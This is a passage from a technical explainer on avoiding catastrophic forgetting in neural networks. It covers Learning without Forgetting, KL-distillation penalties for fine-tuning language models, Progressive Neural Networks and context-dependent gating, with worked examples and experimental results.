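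It is less clear how much this ageing hurts in practice. Ritter and colleagues tested this by letting one version of their method use the old data between tasks to recompute every task's curvature at the current weights. On Permuted MNIST, this made no significant difference. On the five image datasets, average accuracy was 85.35% with fresh curvature and 85.40% with the stored values, and the diagonal version did not benefit either. The penalty may have kept the weights close enough to their old values for the stored estimates to remain usable. The networks were small, however, and the result may not carry over to language models, whose importances can drift during fine-tuning.

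## Learning without Forgetting: preserving outputs instead of weights

Learning without Forgetting penalises changes in a network's outputs rather than its weights, so it needs no estimate of each weight's importance. Weights that compensate for one another are a major problem for a diagonal penalty but not for this method, because two such weights can change a great deal without penalty if the output stays the same.

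Li and Hoiem (2016) developed Learning without Forgetting for image classifiers. Without the old task's images, they ran the new task's images through the old network and used its outputs as training targets. A network trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and beaches still assigns each scene a probability when given a close-up of a sparrow. Even if none of the scenes is right, the probabilities record how the old network behaves, and training can try to preserve them.

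Learning without Forgetting never needs the old data, whereas EWC needs it once, to compute how important each weight is. Li and Hoiem could therefore protect downloaded networks against forgetting.

### The procedure and the loss

The network has layers that all tasks share and a separate head for each task. Adding a task takes four steps.

1. Run each new image through the existing network and store the probabilities from every old head.
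2. Add a head for the new task, with random weights.
3. Freeze everything else and train the new head until it stops improving. Li and Hoiem call this the warm-up.
4. Train all the weights together, using the new labels as targets for the new head and the stored probabilities as targets for the old heads.

The loss in the last step is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \lambda_o\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} + \mathcal{R}$$

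The first term is the usual classification loss on the new labels. The last is weight decay, a mild pull on all weights towards zero. The weighting λ_o has the same role as the penalty strength in EWC, and Li and Hoiem set it to 1 in most experiments. The middle term is the distillation loss, which other researchers had introduced to train a small network to imitate a larger one. For one image and one old head, it is

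$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} = -\sum_k y'_k \log \hat{y}'_k, \qquad y'_k = \frac{y_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j y_j^{1/T}}, \qquad \hat{y}'_k = \frac{\hat{y}_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j \hat{y}_j^{1/T}}$$

Here y_k is the stored probability of class k and ŷ_k is the current one. A temperature T above 1 flattens both sets of probabilities, and Li and Hoiem used T = 2. When a network had several old heads, they added up the losses.

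### An example with two classes

Suppose an old head assigns logits of 2 and 0 to an image, giving probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. A temperature of 2 halves the logits, so the targets become 0.73 and 0.27. The table shows how the loss changes as the network's logits for this image drift during training on the new task.

| Current logits | Probabilities at T = 2 | Distillation loss | Excess over the minimum |
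|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 (no drift) | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.582 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.62 and 0.38 | 0.609 | 0.026 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.111 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.27 and 0.73 | 1.044 | 0.462 |
| 4 and 0 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.665 | 0.083 |

Even without drift, the loss is 0.582 rather than zero, but this constant has no effect on training. The amount above it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. In the last row, the network has become more confident in the first class. Ordinary training on labels would reward this change, but distillation also penalises it, because the aim is to reproduce the old output, not to improve on it.

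The temperature matters more when there are many classes. At T = 1, logits of 6, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.980, 0.018 and 0.002, so the two unlikely classes hardly affect the loss. At T = 2 the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so the loss also depends on which of those two classes the old network gave the higher probability. In practice, Li and Hoiem found that simpler measures of the distance between outputs worked almost as well.

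For small changes, this penalty is closely related to EWC. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, point out that a KL penalty on the outputs is approximately a quadratic penalty on the weights. If the weights move by a small amount δ, then at a temperature of 1

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta$$

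F is the full Fisher matrix, including the interactions between weights that EWC discards. Distillation gets the benefit of the full matrix without computing it. It also compares real outputs at every step, so it does not depend on an approximation that holds only near the old weights. But this F describes how weight changes affect outputs on the new task's inputs, while forgetting depends on how they affect outputs on the old task's inputs.

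### The original experiments

Li and Hoiem began with AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, already trained on either ImageNet (more than a million images in 1,000 object classes) or Places365 (about 1.6 million images in 365 scene classes). They then added a smaller task, classifying everyday objects, bird species or indoor scenes, with 5,000 to 6,000 training images. They also tried the MNIST digits, where they expected the method to do badly.

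"Learning without Forgetting" compares its method with joint training, fine-tuning and feature extraction. Fine-tuning trains the shared layers on the new labels alone. Feature extraction freezes the shared layers and trains a new classifier on their output, so accuracy on the old task cannot change. Each cell in the table below gives the old-task score, then the new-task score, averaged over three runs.

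| Old task → new task | Feature extraction | Fine-tuning | Learning without Forgetting | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → everyday objects | 57.0 / 75.6 | 55.3 / 75.8 | 56.2 / 76.1 | 56.9 / 75.9 |
| ImageNet → birds | 57.0 / 52.5 | 50.9 / 57.0 | 54.7 / 57.7 | 55.3 / 56.6 |
| Places365 → birds | 51.7 / 22.5 | 43.3 / 35.8 | 47.9 / 34.8 | 50.2 / 36.3 |
| ImageNet → digits | 57.1 / 98.5 | 47.0 / 99.3 | 49.8 / 99.3 | 57.0 / 99.3 |

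When the two tasks had similar images, as in the first row, the method came within a point of joint training on the old task. With bird close-ups, which look little like scenes, it lost 3.8 points on the old task, compared with 8.4 for fine-tuning and 1.5 for joint training. With handwritten digits, it lost more than seven points. Joint training lost almost nothing, so the network had room for both tasks. The method did worse because images of digits were a poor substitute for photographs of objects.

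Li and Hoiem were surprised that their method often beat fine-tuning on the new task as well, and suggested using it instead of fine-tuning even when performance on the old task doesn't matter. Their own test of the warm-up weakens this advice. With ImageNet as the old task and birds as the new one, fine-tuning without a warm-up reached 59.8% on birds, up from the 57.7% in the table, while Learning without Forgetting without a warm-up reached 59.9%. This nearly eliminated the method's advantage on birds, though an advantage of about one point remained on indoor scenes.

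The same test makes the method look better at preserving accuracy on the old task. Without the warm-up, fine-tuning reduced ImageNet accuracy to 42.5%, while Learning without Forgetting kept it at 53.5%. A new head with random weights probably sends large, meaningless gradients into the shared layers, and the distillation loss limits their effect on the old task's outputs.

VGG, a larger network than AlexNet, scored 60.6% on ImageNet after learning to classify birds with Learning without Forgetting, compared with 68.6% after joint training. So the claim that the method performs about as well as joint training holds for AlexNet but not for VGG.

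Two simpler ways of staying close to the old network also worked less well. Cutting the learning rate of the shared layers to a tenth gave 52.2% on ImageNet and 54.9% on the birds, worse than Learning without Forgetting on both. A uniform penalty on weight changes gave results between those of fine-tuning and feature extraction. Li and Hoiem attribute this to the way many small weight changes can add up to a large change in the output. They did not test a penalty weighted by importance.

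Another group independently developed a nearly identical method, called A-LTM, but concluded that the old data was necessary. That group had trained on small datasets first and then on large ones. Li and Hoiem think this choice of tasks explains most of the disagreement, and argue that starting from a well-trained network is more realistic.

### New images test only part of the old function

The distillation loss constrains the old heads only on the images it uses. A very small network shows what can go wrong. A shared unit computes h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the old head multiplies h by a. The old task's input is (1, 1), and training ended at w₁ = w₂ = a = 1, so the old output is 2. The new task has input (1, 0) and target 3, and its head multiplies h by b, which starts at 1. On the new input, the old head's output is aw₁ = 1, so the loss with λ_o = 1 is

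$$(b w_1 - 3)^2 + (a w_1 - 1)^2$$

Gradient descent with very small steps ends at about w₁ = 1.64, a = 0.61 and b = 1.83, where both loss terms are zero. The old head still gives exactly 1 on the new input, but its output on the old input has fallen from 2 to 1.61, a change the loss doesn't measure. Distillation still helped, because plain fine-tuning would have moved this output to 2.73. A warm-up would have prevented the change by raising b to 3 before anything else moved.

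Rannen Triki, Aljundi and colleagues (2017), in *Encoder Based Lifelong Learning*, argue that distillation on the old images would be a reasonable substitute for the old loss, but that using new images instead loses information. More information is lost as the two distributions of images diverge, and if they are unrelated, the method doesn't guarantee that performance on the old task is preserved. Sodhani, Faramarzi and colleagues (2022), in *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning*, explain that the method works because natural images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel patterns, so photographs for one task can serve as a rough sample of the photographs for another.

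Learning without Forgetting is best suited to new data from the same source as the old. Hess and colleagues tested this case with their randomly divided image datasets, and the method retained about as much as the stored copies of the network, which forgot nothing. Like those copies, it did worse than joint training, because distillation can pass on only what the old network had already learned.

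Errors can also build up over a longer sequence of tasks. When a third task arrives, the method records new targets for the first task from the current network, which the second task has already altered. Training then preserves the altered outputs, and no term in the loss pulls them back towards the original ones. In experiments by Rannen Triki and colleagues, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 57.0% to 55.4% after the network learned indoor scenes, and to 53.3% after it then learned birds. They also cite two earlier studies of longer sequences. One found that errors built up even when all the tasks came from the same source, and the other found that performance dropped when the sources differed.

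### Protecting the features as well

Rannen Triki and colleagues propose protecting the features that an old task relies on, as well as its outputs. After training on a task, they train a small autoencoder, a network that compresses the output of the shared convolutional layers into a code of only 100 numbers (300 for ImageNet) and then reconstructs that output from the code. The training loss also penalises reconstructions on which the task's classifier performs poorly, so the code has to keep the information that the classifier needs.

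During training on the next task, the loss includes the term

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\big\lVert \sigma(W F(x)) - \sigma(W F^*(x)) \big\rVert^2$$

where F(x) is the current feature vector for a new image x, F*(x) is the vector before training began, W holds the autoencoder's encoding weights and σ is a function that squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. Features can change freely as long as their codes stay the same. Each autoencoder takes up about 3 megabytes, compared with 250 for the network, but training it requires the old data.

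| Sequence | Method | First task | Second task | Third task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, scenes, birds | Fine-tuning | 37.5% | 45.6% | 58.1% |
| | Learning without Forgetting | 53.3% | 63.5% | 57.2% |
| | With autoencoders | 54.9% | 64.7% | 56.9% |
| Flowers, scenes, birds | Fine-tuning | 51.2% | 48.1% | 58.5% |
| | Learning without Forgetting | 81.1% | 59.1% | 52.3% |
| | With autoencoders | 82.8% | 61.2% | 51.2% |

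The autoencoders improved accuracy on the earlier tasks by one or two points and slightly reduced it on the last, for an average gain of less than a point. A much larger gain was unlikely because the extra term still uses only new images. Rannen Triki and colleagues recognise this limitation and suggest that a future version could use the autoencoders to generate data when the new images do not represent the old ones well.

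### The 2021 defence

By 2021 many papers had used Learning without Forgetting as a baseline that their methods beat, and the usual view was that it failed on long sequences of tasks. Oren and Wolf (2021), in *In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning*, blamed the networks those papers used. On CIFAR-100 divided into 20 tasks, an AlexNet-like network with dropout in every layer scored 31.3%. Without dropout, the same network scored 75.5%, and its average accuracy loss on earlier tasks fell from 54 points to 3. Oren and Wolf suggest that dropout weakens the protection because it is applied regardless of which weights the old tasks need. Li and Hoiem had also used dropout, but only in the fully connected layers of a pretrained network, and saw no such collapse.

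Wider networks also helped, while deeper ones did not. Oren and Wolf then added data augmentation, randomly shifting, mirroring and changing the colours of the training images. They expected this to reduce overfitting and narrow the gap between the tasks' inputs, because more varied images test more of the old function. Each cell below gives the result without augmentation, then with it, averaged over five runs using a wide network and task labels. Negative backward transfer means forgetting.

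| Benchmark | Accuracy | Backward transfer | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | 64.2 → 80.3 | −2.0 → −0.2 | 72.3 → 85.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 71.2 → 83.7 | −2.9 → −0.6 | 80.2 → 89.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 79.4 → 86.6 | −3.7 → −1.5 | 86.1 → 93.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 40 tasks | 72.6 → 78.6 | −4.5 → −2.1 | 80.3 → 86.7 |

These results refute the claim that the method cannot handle long sequences, but they only weakly support the idea that augmentation works by covering more of the old inputs. With five tasks, augmentation raised accuracy by 16 points but reduced forgetting by less than two, and joint training gained 13 points from the same augmentation. Most of the benefit therefore came from less overfitting. With 40 tasks, the gap to joint training did not shrink. Each sequence was a random split of a single dataset, so the images in different tasks were very similar.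 The experiments did not test how the method would do on tasks as different as objects and digits.

### Distilling from an earlier copy of a language model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Fine-tuning it on a small dataset can damage abilities that the dataset does not exercise. The equivalent of Learning without Forgetting is to keep a copy of the original model and penalise the KL divergence between its predictions and those of the model being fine-tuned.

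The original method used image classifiers with separate heads for the old and new tasks, so the new labels and the old outputs apply to different parts of the network. A language model has a single output for all tasks. If the penalty uses the new task's own examples, the labels pull each prediction towards the new answer while the penalty pulls it back towards the old one, which affects how well the method works.

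Riemer and colleagues measured the effect on both forgetting and learning. They fine-tuned four Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, separately on five tasks, including simplifying a text and writing a headline. Each task had 1,000 training examples, and each result is an average over seven runs. They trained only low-rank adapters, less than 0.5% of the size of the model. Switching off the adapter restores the earlier model, so keeping a copy of it took no extra memory. Forgetting is the drop in the average score on six general tests, covering areas such as programming, factual knowledge and following instructions. Learning is the gain on the new task, measured by how similar the model's answers are to reference answers. The models scored about 81 on this measure before fine-tuning. Both figures are averages over the four models.

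| Penalty strength | Forgetting | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Without a penalty, the largest model's score on the general tests fell from 68.3 to 47.4, below the 48.1 that the smallest model had scored before any fine-tuning. A penalty of 0.01 reduced forgetting by more than 90% and learning by a little over a quarter. At 0.1, the model forgot nothing but learned little, as the conflict between labels and penalty would suggest. The weakest penalty nearly halved forgetting while the models learned slightly more than they did without a penalty, so the benefit does not come only from learning less.

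Surprisingly, a penalty on headline-writing examples can protect the ability to program. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer evidence that changes in output on the new task predict forgetting on other tasks well. They trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones and to classify pictures of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone in many different ways. The KL divergence from the earlier network, measured only on digits, explained 96% of the variation in how much the runs forgot about clothing. The Fisher-weighted change in the parameters explained 58%, even though the Fisher values were computed on the old task's inputs. In language models, the KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

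Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the link by varying the training labels. On the digit task, any even digit counted as a right answer for an even image, so many sets of labels were equally correct. Training on the set closest to the earlier network's outputs gave the best balance of learning and forgetting that they observed. They say they do not know why a shift on the new task should damage old abilities.

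The relationship may not be general. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) repeated the measurement on two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Larger divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less forgetting on another dataset of biomedical questions. Each correlation is based on only six trained models, so this is weak evidence against the relationship, but enough to make relying on it unwise.

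Other researchers avoid the conflict between labels and penalty by applying the two to different text. *SelfAug* (2025) matches the original model's predictions on the input sequence, not on the answer. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), a study that taught models an invented verb, applied the penalty to random sentences from Wikipedia and books, 100 at each training step. SDFT, described in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), instead changes the training targets to the predictions the current model makes when its prompt includes a demonstration of the task.

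A language model can also generate a substitute for its old data, which addresses the main weakness of Learning without Forgetting. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave a Llama model with about a billion parameters only the marker that opens a text, and it produced passages resembling its original training data, such as fairy tales, medical abstracts and computer code. They then fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, with a KL penalty on the generated passages. The penalty removed almost all the forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge.

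The penalty worked equally well on text from another model's public training data. Ordinary next-token training on that text caused more forgetting than fine-tuning alone. Marek and colleagues suggest that ordinary training makes the model learn an unfamiliar distribution, whereas the penalty only discourages changes in its predictions. Preserving the old model's outputs seems to matter more here than reproducing the old inputs exactly.

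Riemer and colleagues had less success with generated text, which they reported was not varied enough to help much. Even good coverage does not always prevent forgetting. Marek and colleagues trained a model of 6 million parameters on English and some Spanish. After very long training, on 17,000 tokens per parameter, the model could not improve its Spanish without losing some of its English, however they set the penalty. A model of the same size with much shorter training, and so with spare capacity, could improve its Spanish without that loss.

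## Progressive Neural Networks: a new set of weights for each task

Weight penalties and distillation use one network for all tasks, so learning a new task can still damage an old one. A Progressive Neural Network prevents this by adding a new set of layers for each task and freezing the earlier ones. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the design in *Progressive Neural Networks* (2016), and several of them also worked on elastic weight consolidation.

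Saving a copy of the network after each task would also prevent forgetting, but Rusu and colleagues point out that someone would still have to choose which copy to start the next task from. In a progressive network, a new task can draw on all the earlier networks at once. Since saved copies can prevent forgetting just as well, the case for progressive networks depends on how much the earlier networks help with new tasks.

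### Adding a column

The set of layers for one task is called a column. Training goes as follows.

1. Train the first column on the first task until it stops improving, then freeze its weights.
2. Add a second column with random weights, and add lateral connections that feed the first column's features into it.
3. Train the second column and its lateral connections on the second task, then freeze them too.
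4. Repeat for each further task, with lateral connections from every earlier column.

Layer i of column k computes

$$h_{k,i} = f\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} U_{k,j,i}\, h_{j,i-1} + W_{k,i}\, h_{k,i-1}\Big)$$

Here h is a list of unit activities, W holds the column's own weights, and U holds the lateral weights from column j. The function f replaces negative numbers with zero in all layers but the last. The first layer of every column receives only the input.

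The two tasks from the first example of forgetting fit into a very small progressive network. Task A requires an output of 2 for the input (1, 1), and task B requires 3 for the input (1, 0). Column 1 has one hidden unit, which adds the two inputs, and its output equals that unit's activity, so it solves task A. Column 2 also has one hidden unit, with random weights of 0.5 and −0.2. Its output is 0.4 times its own hidden activity plus 0.1 times column 1's, where 0.1 is the weight of the lateral connection.

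For the input (1, 0), column 1's hidden unit computes 1 and column 2's computes 0.5. Column 2 then outputs 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3. Gradient descent on task B with very small steps raises column 2's first weight to 1.36, its output weight to 1.33 and the lateral weight to 1.19. The output becomes 1.33 × 1.36 + 1.19 × 1, which is 3, with about 40% coming from column 1.

| Input | Column 1 output | Column 2 output |
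|---|---|---|
| Task B (1, 0), before training on B | 1 | 0.3 |
| Task B (1, 0), after training on B | 1 | 3 |
| Task A (1, 1), before training on B | 2 | 0.32 |
| Task A (1, 1), after training on B | 2 | 3.93 |

In practice, Rusu and colleagues replaced the plain lateral connections with small networks called adapters:

$$h_{k,i} = f\Big(U_{k,i}\, f\big(V_{k,i}\, \alpha_{k,i}\, h_{<k,\,i-1}\big) + W_{k,i}\, h_{k,i-1}\Big)$$

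The vector h with subscript <k concatenates the features of all earlier columns. A learned scalar α rescales them, because the size of activations can vary widely between columns. The matrix V compresses the result, and U passes it to the new column. α started at 1, 0.1 or 0.01, so in some runs the new column began almost independent of the old ones.

In the Atari experiments, each column had three convolutional layers with 12 feature maps each. A feature map records how strongly one filter responds at each position in the image. These layers were followed by a layer of 256 units, whose output the column used to compute a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward.

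### Why the old outputs cannot change

Training a new column cannot change the outputs of the old columns, for two reasons. The optimiser holds every weight in the old columns constant, including the lateral weights that connect them to still older columns. Lateral connections also run only from old columns to new ones, so no activity in an old column depends on anything in a new one.

Training on the new task cannot change the old columns' output for a given input. Their first layer applies the same weights to the same input as before, so its activities are the same. Each later layer then applies the same weights to the same activities, up to the output.

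This holds no matter how different the tasks are or how long training lasts. But the proof is about each column's output, so the system keeps its performance on task A only if it uses the output of column 1. In the example, column 2 outputs 3.93 instead of 2 for task A's input.

The proof also assumes that everything else the column uses stays fixed. Batch normalisation, a common technique for speeding up training, rescales activations using running averages of their mean and variance. These averages are not trained weights, and they can keep updating as new data passes through. *Continual Learning via Local Module Composition* (2021) warns that a network can forget in this way without any change to its parameters. Freezing the averages along with the column prevents this.

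### The 2016 experiments

Rusu and colleagues tested transfer with agents that learned games by trial and error. They compared the progressive network with four baselines:

- Baseline 1 was a single column trained from scratch on the new game.
- Baseline 2 was a column trained on an earlier game, with only its output layer retrained.
- Baseline 3 was the same pretrained column with all its weights retrained, which is full fine-tuning.
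- Baseline 4 had two columns, but the first was frozen with random weights. It controlled for the size of the network, since it had the extra units and connections without any learned features.

The transfer score was the area under the learning curve, meaning the average game score over the whole of training, as a percentage of baseline 1's. An agent can therefore score higher by learning faster as well as by finishing with a better result. If one agent climbs steadily from 0 to 20 points over training, and another climbs steadily from 0 to 20 by the halfway point and stays there, their averages are 10 and 15. The second agent scores 150% relative to the first, although both finish at 20 points.

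The games fell into three groups. The first consisted of versions of Pong with added noise, a different background, a zoomed image or a flipped screen. In the second, agents learned up to three Atari games (Pong, River Raid and Seaquest) and then one of 12 others. The third was Labyrinth, a set of 3D mazes in which the agent collects good items such as apples and avoids bad ones such as lemons. Each cell gives the mean transfer score, then the median.

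| Network | Pong versions | Atari | Labyrinth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. From scratch | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| 2. Output layer retrained | 35 / 7 | 41 / 21 | 88 / 85 |
| 3. Full fine-tuning | 181 / 160 | 133 / 110 | 235 / 112 |
| 4. Random first column | 134 / 131 | 96 / 95 | 185 / 108 |
| Progressive, two columns | 209 / 169 | 132 / 112 | 491 / 115 |
| Progressive, three columns | 222 / 183 | 140 / 111 | – |
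| Progressive, four columns | – | 141 / 116 | – |

With two columns, the progressive network scored higher than full fine-tuning on the Pong versions (209% to 181%) and about the same on Atari (132% to 133%). With four columns, its Atari score rose to 141%. However, the four-column network had trained on three earlier games and the fine-tuned network on only one, so the extra training may explain some of its lead over fine-tuning.

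On Pong, baseline 4 reached 134% with a frozen column of random weights, achieving about a third of the two-column network's gain over training from scratch. Some of that gain therefore did not come from what the first column had learned. On Atari the random column didn't help, so the two-column network's gain there, though smaller, is better evidence of transfer.

The 491% average for the mazes is dominated by a few levels where the agent trained from scratch did badly. The median was 115%, barely above the 112% for fine-tuning.

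Progressive networks seem to have had an advantage over fine-tuning when the old game was little help in learning the new one. They showed positive transfer on eight of the 12 Atari target games and negative transfer on two, while fine-tuning showed positive transfer on only five. Pretraining on Seaquest slowed learning of Gopher, a very different game, in a fine-tuned network but not in a progressive one.

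Every result is an average of the best 3 of 25 runs, which had different random seeds and training settings. The scores therefore show what each method could achieve after a search, rather than what a typical run would give. The summary figures also have no error margins, so the two-point differences between some of the medians are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

### Measuring which old features were reused

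Because the old columns stay intact, it is possible to measure how much a trained agent relies on each one. Rusu and colleagues used the Fisher information for this, but took the gradient with respect to activities instead of weights. For feature m in layer i of column k, they computed

$$\hat F_{k,i}(m) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi(a \mid s)}{\partial \hat h_{k,i,m}}\right)^2\right]$$

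where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s, and ĥ is the feature's activity, rescaled so that layers and columns are comparable. A high value means that a small change in the feature would change the agent's behaviour a lot. Comparing these values across the columns at one layer gives each column's share of the influence.

As we saw with EWC, the Fisher information describes only tiny changes, so Rusu and colleagues also tested larger ones. They added random noise to one layer of one column at a time and found the amount that halved the game score. The less noise this took, the more the agent depended on that layer. The measure uses the inverse of the noise variance, so if halving the score took a variance of 0.5 in the old column and 2 in the new one, the old column's share would be 2/(2 + 0.5), or 80%. On the Pong versions, the two methods gave very similar shares. The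 noise test was too slow to use on all the games.

The pattern of feature reuse on Pong makes sense. When the screen was flipped horizontally, the new column reused the old convolutional layers but had to relearn the fully connected layer, because the ball and paddle were in different places. When the screen was zoomed, the column needed new features in the second convolutional layer but not the first. An agent trained on normal Pong needed some new low-level features to cope with noise, whereas one trained on the noisy version could reuse all its visual features on the clean one. Only one of the eight feature maps in the first layer of the original Pong column contributed meaningfully, and the later columns reused it.

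In the Atari experiments, transfer across 72 three-column networks was worst when the last column depended completely on the old convolutional layers and learned no visual features of its own. Transfer was best when the last column added new features to the old ones, and lower when it relied heavily on new features alone.

Rusu and colleagues suggest two explanations. The old features may let training settle quickly into a poor solution and get stuck there. Or they may be good enough for a mediocre strategy, so that the agent stops exploring before it finds a better one. But the evidence is a correlation, and the causation could also run the other way. A column that failed to learn for some unrelated reason would have both a low score and few useful features of its own.

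### Transfer in later experiments

A few months later, Rusu, Večerík and colleagues (2016) applied the method to a real robot arm in *Sim-to-Real Robot Learning from Pixels with Progressive Nets*. They trained a first column to reach for a target in simulation, which took about 50 million steps and would have taken 53 days on the real arm. They then added a much smaller column and trained it on the arm for about four hours. It scored 34 points, and anything above 30 counted as good performance. Fine-tuning the simulated column gave a lower score, and a network trained from scratch earned no reward.

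The robot version differed from the original mainly in how it initialised a new column. A new column with a random output layer starts by acting at random, and on a real robot it might never find a reward. The team therefore copied the old column's output weights onto the lateral connections and set the new column's own output weights to zero. The new column began with exactly the old column's behaviour and could improve from there.

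Later comparisons suggest that starting from the old behaviour matters a lot when tasks are similar. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano, 2024) compared progressive networks with fine-tuning that saved a copy of the network after each task, so neither method could forget. In the table, a transfer of 0 means no advantage over training from scratch, and 1 means perfect performance from the first step. Final performance is the average success rate over all tasks.

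| Task sequence | Transfer: saved copies | Transfer: progressive | Final: saved copies | Final: progressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 robot manipulation tasks | −0.21 | −0.04 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 10 modes of Space Invaders | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| 7 modes of Freeway | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.47 |

On the two Atari sequences, where every task was a variation on one game, saved copies did much better than the progressive network. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same result on these sequences, with transfer on Space Invaders of 0.06 for progressive networks and 0.65 for fine-tuning. On the robot tasks, the progressive network did slightly better, but the results varied so much between runs that this difference means little.

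This is probably because fine-tuning starts with the whole old strategy, while a new column receives only features and has to learn how to use them. Malagón and colleagues also tested their own method, in which each new module receives the actions that earlier modules would choose. It matched or beat the saved copies on both Atari sequences. Schwarz and colleagues found that starting from random weights can work better when tasks are more varied. They reused a single column, with lateral connections to a second network that stored earlier skills. After five different Atari games, the column scored 128% of the single-task result on the next game if it was reset to random weights, and 101% if it kept its weights.

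This explanation doesn't account for the original Pong results, where the tasks were also very similar and progressive networks beat fine-tuning. The learning algorithm and the practice of reporting the best runs were different.

Lateral connections can also hurt performance. Kushawaha, Swikir and Abu-Dakka (2026), in *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts*, trained robot policies on 12 simulated tasks, with 50 demonstrations of each. Separate policies trained from scratch succeeded 90.3% of the time on average, compared with 77.4% for a standard progressive network. The progressive network did worse overall only because it scored zero on two tasks, assembly and placing an object on a shelf. On the other ten it averaged 92.9%, slightly above the 90.7% for the separate policies.

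Kushawaha and colleagues attribute such failures to irrelevant features from unrelated columns. They give each earlier column a learned gate at each layer, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its signal, and use smaller lateral connections. This raised the average to 97.8%, with 94.0% on assembly and 91.3% on the shelf task. Because they made both changes together, the gates may not account for all of the improvement. Their standard version also had plain lateral connections that were always on, whereas the 2016 adapters included the learned scale α, which could have reduced unhelpful signals.

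The benefit can disappear in image classification. On the 50 alphabets of Omniglot, Schwarz and colleagues measured 86.5% accuracy for progressive networks and 88.3% for separate networks with no connections between them.

### Choosing a column without a task label

Rusu and colleagues assumed that the system would receive the task label at test time and left other cases to future work, so the original method is limited to task-incremental learning.

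One solution is to infer the label from the input. *Expert Gate* (2016) describes a system in which each task has its own network and a small autoencoder trained on the same data. An autoencoder reconstructs familiar inputs better than unfamiliar ones, so the system runs every autoencoder on the input and uses the network whose autoencoder makes the smallest error. As with separate heads, a wrong inference selects the wrong network, which is more likely when tasks have similar inputs.

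*Hierarchical Orchestra of Policies* (Cannon and Şimşek, 2024) can use several saved policies at once instead of choosing a single network. The agent stores the situations it met in successful episodes. It then activates every saved policy that has met a situation very similar to the current one, and combines their outputs with those of the policy it is training. On three pairs of video games, it performed about as well as a progressive network that received the task labels. But training can still alter a saved policy in the situations that activate it, so the method does not guarantee that the agent won't forget.

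The task label may be easier to find for robots that take spoken or written instructions. Kushawaha and colleagues store a short description of each column's skill and use a language model to match the instruction to a description. In one test, they withheld the column for opening drawers. The language model tried the columns for opening doors and for reaching, and when both failed, it requested training for a new column.

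### What old tasks cannot gain

Freezing a column's weights prevents it from forgetting its task, but also from improving at it. If a later column learns a better way to detect the ball in Pong, the first column still uses its own worse method. Schwarz and colleagues list this lack of positive backward transfer as a drawback of the design. A column trained on too little data, or on data with errors, keeps the resulting faults unless someone retrains it, and retraining would change the features that every later column depends on.

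The order of the tasks matters more than in joint training, because the first column never benefits from any other task, while the last can draw on all of them. The network also grows with every task, and *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Zuffer, Burke and Harandi, 2025) lists long task sequences as a weakness of such methods. A fixed-size network can avoid this growth by giving each task only some of its units or weights.

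## Context-dependent gating and masks: separate parts of one network

The simplest way to divide one network among several tasks is to choose each task's units at random. Masse, Grant and Freedman (2018) did this in *Alleviating catastrophic forgetting using context-dependent gating and synaptic stabilization* and called the method context-dependent gating. They took the idea from neuroscience. When an animal switches tasks, a mostly separate set of branches of its neurons becomes active, so learning one task changes few of the connections that another task needs.

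### Random gates

For each task, the method draws a random set of hidden units, about 80% of them, and switches them off whenever the network works on that task, in training and in testing. The activity of layer l on task t is

$$h_l = g_l^{(t)} \odot f\big(W_l\, h_{l-1} + b_l\big)$$

Here W_l and b_l are the layer's weights and biases, f replaces negative numbers with zero, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The gate g is a list of zeros and ones, fixed for each task.

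A closed gate protects a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. It sets the unit's output to zero, so none of these weights affect the loss and their gradients are zero. But the method does not freeze any weights, so a later task that opens the same gates can overwrite the weights between them.

### How the overlaps add up

A weight between two gated layers takes part in a task only if the units at both ends are active. With 20% of the units active, the probability of this is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so each task uses 4% of these weights. The gates for different tasks are independent, so a second task uses only 4% of the first task's weights and hardly interferes with it.

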